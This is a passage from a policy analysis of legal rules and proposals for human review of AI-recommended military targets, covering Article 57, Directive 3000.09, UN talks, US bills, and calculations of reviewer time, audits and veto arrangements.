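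## Rules and proposals for human review of fast targeting

Commanders can skip optional reviews, so civilians depend heavily on the checks that law and policy require. None of the main rules sets a minimum time for a person to examine a target, and several cover weapons but not the software that recommends targets.

### The duty to verify a target

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones. When in doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a school or home is not serving a military purpose. Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not one.

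The United States and Israel have not ratified the treaty. However, according to Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the duty to verify is probably part of customary law, which also binds states that never joined the treaty.

States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practical in the circumstances, including military ones. A captain with 40 seconds before a missile hits can do far less checking than a commander who plans to bomb a building next week. It is harder to say what the duty requires of a commander who chose a pace that left no time to check. If that pace counts as one of the circumstances, commanders can reduce their own duty by ordering more strikes. If the duty also covers the choice of pace, a command may attack only as many targets a day as its staff can properly verify. The wording of Article 57 supports the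 stricter reading, because it applies to people who plan attacks as well as to those who launch them.

Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage of using software such as Lavender, though he does not vouch for the press accounts of that system. Officers decide which groups they may lawfully attack, choose a method for sorting people into those groups, select the features the method will use, classify people, and finally identify and locate each target. Most legal discussion has focused on the operator at the end, who has the least time.

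Work at the earlier stages can save reviewers' time. If engineers spent 200 hours finding and removing one misleading feature, such as frequent changes of phone, they would improve every score on a list of 37,000 people. Giving reviewers five more minutes for each name would take over 3,000 hours, and they might still miss the error.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, holds that people must make the legal judgements themselves. In its comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an ICRC report by Arthur Holland Michel, it accepts that software can inform those judgements. But it considers that relying on a single system's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target probably does not satisfy the law. Having a second person review the same output would not obviously solve this problem.

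Attackers must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) warns that fast, large-scale use of software can reduce this judgement to a calculation. A reviewer with one minute can confirm that an estimate of 18 civilian deaths is below a limit of 20. Deciding whether 18 deaths would be excessive for killing one junior militant takes longer, and being under the limit does not settle it.

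### Human judgement and human control

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive specifies no length of time, so a commander could argue that five seconds of judgement is appropriate for one target and an hour for another.

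The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It applies to a missile that picks its own target but does not appear to apply to software like Maven, which recommends a target for a separate missile.

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, but as far as is publicly known, the Pentagon had not issued the update by early December. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by decision support systems' recommendations, and which civilian protection staff would deal with the risks (Gallego, 2026). In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to tighten its definitions because people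 routinely confuse the categories of weapon.

The Pentagon revised its unpublished targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine as describing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true because the doctrine describes a possible future.

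The difference between approving strikes and monitoring them matters most when staff are overloaded. Suppose software proposes 100 strikes and the reviewer has time to examine only 60. The other 40 do not happen if each strike needs the reviewer's approval, but they go ahead unexamined if the reviewer only has the chance to intervene.

Campaigners and many governments want a stronger standard called meaningful human control, under which a person must have enough information, time and authority to shape or stop an attack. *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) reports broad support for prohibiting autonomous weapons that operate without such control or that target people. Investigators can test a strike against these three conditions. At Minab, the officers who approved the strike had authority, but most lacked independent information about the building.

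Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, explain why having a person present does not guarantee human control. People may misunderstand the system, be unable to see some of its steps, react too slowly, or defer to it through automation bias. Wood and Rebera's remedy relies more on well-trained judgement than on rules, because an experienced soldier may notice a reason to hold fire that no programmer foresaw.

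To show the value of a human decision, they imagine software that flags an unarmed man as a threat. A person then watches the video, sees no weapon and prevents the attack. The reviewer can correct the software because the video provides evidence against its answer. Without such evidence, even an expert has little basis for an intuitive judgement. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition would rarely hold for someone who never learns which approvals were wrong.

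### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, its members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on these weapons. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

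Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". It fell short of the binding treaty that the UN Secretary-General had sought by the end of 2026. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger wording (WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). The convention works by consensus, so any member can stop an agreement.

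Some supporters of a treaty would rather negotiate through the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. A month before the conference, 163 states in one of its committees backed a call for negotiations. A treaty agreed in the General Assembly could be stricter, but it would not bind military powers that refused to join. Those powers stay involved when negotiations run by consensus, but they can then weaken the text.

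Even a strict treaty might not have changed the decisions in Gaza or at Minab. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, whereas people formally approved the attacks in both places. Dorsey attributes the lack of attention to decision-support software partly to an assumption that human oversight will correct its mistakes. The experiments on machine advice give good reason to doubt that assumption.

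The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) defines AI as machines performing tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, which is wide enough to include decision support. But the declaration is not binding, and it too leaves each state to decide how much time its reviewers should have.

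| Rule or proposal | Legal force | Decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 of Additional Protocol I | Binding on parties, and probably on others through custom | Covered, because the duty applies however staff choose targets |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the US military | Apparently not, unless it is part of a weapon |
| Political Declaration | Not binding | Covered |
| Planned UN instrument | Undecided | Outside the subject of the talks |
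| Gillibrand's bill | Not yet law | Covered |

### Congress and the approval button

The bill in the last row is the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June. It names target recommendation as a high-consequence use of AI. Before the military could use such a system in operations, a very senior official would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested it realistically, recorded its known limitations and ways of failing, and trained people to override it. This would address one failure reported after Minab, which was that some staff had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. None of the bill's eight minimum requirements specifies a length of time for reviewing a target.

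In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence policy bill that has a better chance of passing, because the Republican majority accepted its AI provisions. Liang reports that it would require human supervision, a way to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It also keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. The two chambers would have to agree on one text.

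On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, explicitly includes decision support. None of the five witnesses it lists represented the Pentagon, which could have explained how much time its reviewers have and what they check.

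### How long reviewers would have

Suppose a command wants to attack 1,000 targets in 24 hours and has 20 reviewers. This staffing is illustrative. If all 20 worked without rest, they would have 28,800 minutes between them, or 28.8 for each target. If five people must check every target, each has less than six minutes. With R reviewers working h hours each, T targets and k checks per target,

minutes per check = (R × h × 60) / (T × k)

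| Reviewers | Hours each works | Targets | Checks per target | Minutes per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 1,000 | 1 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 24 | 1,000 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 250 | 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 30 |
| 20 | 10 | 80 | 5 | 30 |

A rule that each check must last at least half an hour would therefore limit 20 people on ten-hour shifts to 80 targets a day. A commander who wanted 1,000 a day would need 250 reviewers.

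Splitting the time among five people helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer catches half of the wrong targets. Only 1 wrong target in 32 gets past all five if their errors are independent, but half still get through if they all read the same file and miss the same things. One reviewer who spent the whole 28.8 minutes looking up a recent photograph and the building's website might well do better.

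Daily averages also hide waiting times. In a simple queueing model, targets arrive at random and checks vary in length. If a lone reviewer is busy for a share b of the time, a target waits on average

b / (1 − b) × the average length of a check

If each check takes ten minutes, the wait is ten minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time and 90 minutes when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. A command that hires only enough staff for an average day will lose fleeting targets on a busy one. It can shorten the wait by keeping some reviewers free or by reviewing urgent targets first. Cutting the check from ten minutes to five would also shorten the wait, but would make the check less accurate.

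Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. The students in the face-matching experiments became more biased as they went on, yet staff are often scheduled as if their judgement were as good in the tenth hour of a shift as in the first.

### More time and more than one source

The ICRC asks armed forces to leave enough time for deliberation and to let users check a system's output against another source. It recommends "tactical patience", or slowing down to learn more before attacking, and notes that militaries already recognise this as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Its references include a US Army guide on preventing such casualties.

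There is good evidence that extra time helps when people are working in seconds, as in the face-matching experiments. The evidence is weaker for longer delays, since the Kabul team did not correct its mistake in eight hours. Commanders would get more from tactical patience if they used it to seek a different kind of evidence. Taking extra time means fewer strikes each day or more staff.

Holbrook and colleagues propose another design, in which people think before they see a machine's answer. However, participants in their own drone game answered first and still usually switched to the machine's answer when the two differed.

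A command could still benefit from keeping each analyst's first answer. An analyst might look at a picture and write "school or clinic" before the software displayed "weapons store". Someone else could then investigate the disagreement, even if the analyst later changed their mind. However, analysts would have to examine the raw evidence for every target, including the many that software classifies correctly. Requiring the analyst and the software to agree before anyone fires would also let more real threats escape.

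The proposal to show reviewers evidence that a target may not be military has some support from testing, because TADMUS's evidence display helped naval teams respond to threats. The ICRC similarly wants users to be able to understand and challenge a system's output. A file for the Minab building could have listed the fence, the public entrances and the analyst's 2019 remarks beside the label "military".

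If the space for contrary evidence on such a display is blank, reviewers may conclude that the target is sound even if nobody looked for problems. The display should therefore distinguish between "searched on this date and found nothing" and "not searched". Filling it in takes staff time, and a crew facing a missile could read only one or two lines.

### Reviewers who can stop a strike

Sami Said suggested red teams after the Kabul strike, and the Pentagon included them in its 2022 plan. Giving a reviewer the power to stop a strike would go further. The main argument for doing so is that weaker arrangements have failed. Commanders reportedly overrode alerts before the Minab strike, and the Truman's staff noticed signs of friendly fire but did not promptly order a cease-fire.

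None of this proves that a veto works. A reviewer can be wrong, and may be too cautious because they will be blamed for a bombed school but not for soldiers who die a week later because a strike was blocked. Commanders also answer for the whole operation and will resist giving the final decision to someone who does not. A compromise is to let an objection hold the strike until a named senior officer overrules it in writing, which leaves the authority with that officer but makes them take responsibility for using it.

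A Pentagon memo signed by Pete Hegseth on 28 September 2026 speeds up approval of equipment for shooting down drones. Officials who reject a request must give a signed explanation, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). These requirements may be sensible for defences that troops urgently need, and the memo does not change the rules for firing them. If a command used the same procedure for targets, refusing a strike would take more work than approving one, and tired reviewers would probably refuse fewer strikes.

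### False targets in training

Admiral Fogarty recommended in 1988 that the Navy include mock airliners in missile exercises. The same idea would suit staff who review buildings as possible targets. Trainers could give them a practice list that includes schools mislabelled as military sites and real bases that look harmless, then tell them which ones they got wrong, which they seldom learn in their daily work.

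Commanders would also learn how good the review is, provided they use enough cases. If a team catches 16 of 20 planted schools, its true success rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If it catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. Trainers also need to count the real bases that the team wrongly rejects.

No trial has yet shown that this kind of practice reduces misidentification in war, and the evidence for realistic shooting practice is mostly about aim. Exercises take staff away from operations, and planted cases can be easier to spot than real mistakes. Trainers should keep false targets out of live lists, because a missed one could lead to an actual attack.

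### Records for later audit

The Senate committee's draft would require records of target selection and a central collection of failures and near-misses. Gillibrand's bill would require logs good enough for investigators to reconstruct what happened. Such records were valuable in the Vincennes investigation. Without the Aegis recordings, Fogarty would have had little basis for rejecting the crew's memory of a diving aircraft.

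Useful logs would record what each reviewer saw, how long they had it open and whether they disagreed with the software. An auditor could then find out that a team had approved 200 targets in an hour, or that nobody had opened the photographs. Viewing time alone is weak evidence of careful review, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

Auditors also need to recheck a random sample of ordinary strikes, including those that drew no complaint. If they recheck 300 and find no mistakes, up to 1% of strikes could still have hit the wrong target. An audit takes people away from checking the next day's targets, and it comes too late for anyone already killed by mistake. Its results may also stay secret, as the Minab investigation has.

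### Objections during an incoming attack

The objection that review gets soldiers killed is strongest when a weapon is already approaching. A crew with 100 seconds cannot carry out five six-minute checks, and Article 57 does not require them to do what is impossible. A fixed minimum review time would be dangerous in this situation. The useful work has to happen earlier: testing IFF equipment, learning when friendly aircraft will return, and practising with harmless contacts.

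An exemption for incoming attacks would need limits, because it would also cover crews who wrongly believed that they were under attack. The officers on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg would have claimed it in good faith. Crews who believe they are under attack should be exempt from a long review but not from every check. For example, a crew with a missile 40 seconds away has time to ask the carrier one question if that would take five seconds.

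The enemy does set the pace in this case. Thirty missiles arriving within 100 seconds leave an average of about three seconds for each, too little for a person to judge them individually. According to the revised US doctrine, the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems, and that is a serious argument for a ship facing such a salvo. Commanders can limit the danger of automatic defence by switching it on only in a small area, for a short time, and after checking for civilian and friendly aircraft.

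But success at sea would not justify giving autonomous weapons the same freedom in a city. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that military autonomy can be useful but is concerned about extending it from tightly limited air defence to ground operations and urban areas. Machine-learning systems can behave unpredictably in conditions unlike their training, and a street contains many more harmless things they might misidentify than empty sea does.

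Faster tools clearly help a crew under attack. If a display takes five seconds to show a trend that an officer would need 40 seconds to work out, the crew gains 35 seconds for other tasks. Commanders cannot use up that time by adding targets, because the enemy decides how many missiles arrive.

### Objections to slowing an offensive

In an offensive, the cost of delay depends on how likely the target is to escape. Suppose that 1 target in 100 is wrong, that a review catches 90% of wrong targets, and that each successful strike on a real target saves five lives. Let q be the chance that a real target escapes during the review, and D the number of people a mistaken strike would kill. Ignoring any real targets that the review wrongly rejects, it saves lives overall if

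0.01 × 0.9 × D > 0.99 × q × 5

If a mistake would kill 150 people, as at a crowded school, the review is worthwhile unless the chance of escape is above 27%, but if it would kill four people in a car, that chance must be below 0.7%. A single minimum time for all targets would therefore be too long for some launchers and too short for many buildings. Commanders could set longer reviews for places that might hold many civilians and attack the most urgent targets first.

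The argument about the enemy's pace is weaker here, though it has some force. The White House memorandum says that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". An army that attacks slowly may give such an opponent time to fire weapons that an earlier strike would have destroyed. That is a reason to hurry when striking weapons that are ready to fire, but not when bombing a depot whose contents cannot reach the battlefield for a month.

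Supporters of targeting software also argue that faster analysis gives people more time to think. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promises commanders faster access to better information, with human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". The ICRC acknowledges that quicker and wider analysis could help attackers comply with the law. Whether it does depends on how many targets commanders add as analysis gets faster.

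Suppose the same 20 reviewers, again working without rest, handle 100 targets in a day. They have 288 minutes for each target, and spend 240 gathering information and 48 checking it. New software then cuts the gathering to 24 minutes.

| Targets a day | Minutes per target | Gathering | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, before the software | 288 | 240 | 48 |
| 100 | 288 | 24 | 264 |
| 400 | 72 | 24 | 48 |
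| 1,000 | 28.8 | 24 | 4.8 |

With the software, the command could attack four times as many targets and still check each one for as long as before. If it attacks 1,000 a day, it checks each target for a tenth as long as before, even though the software works as promised.
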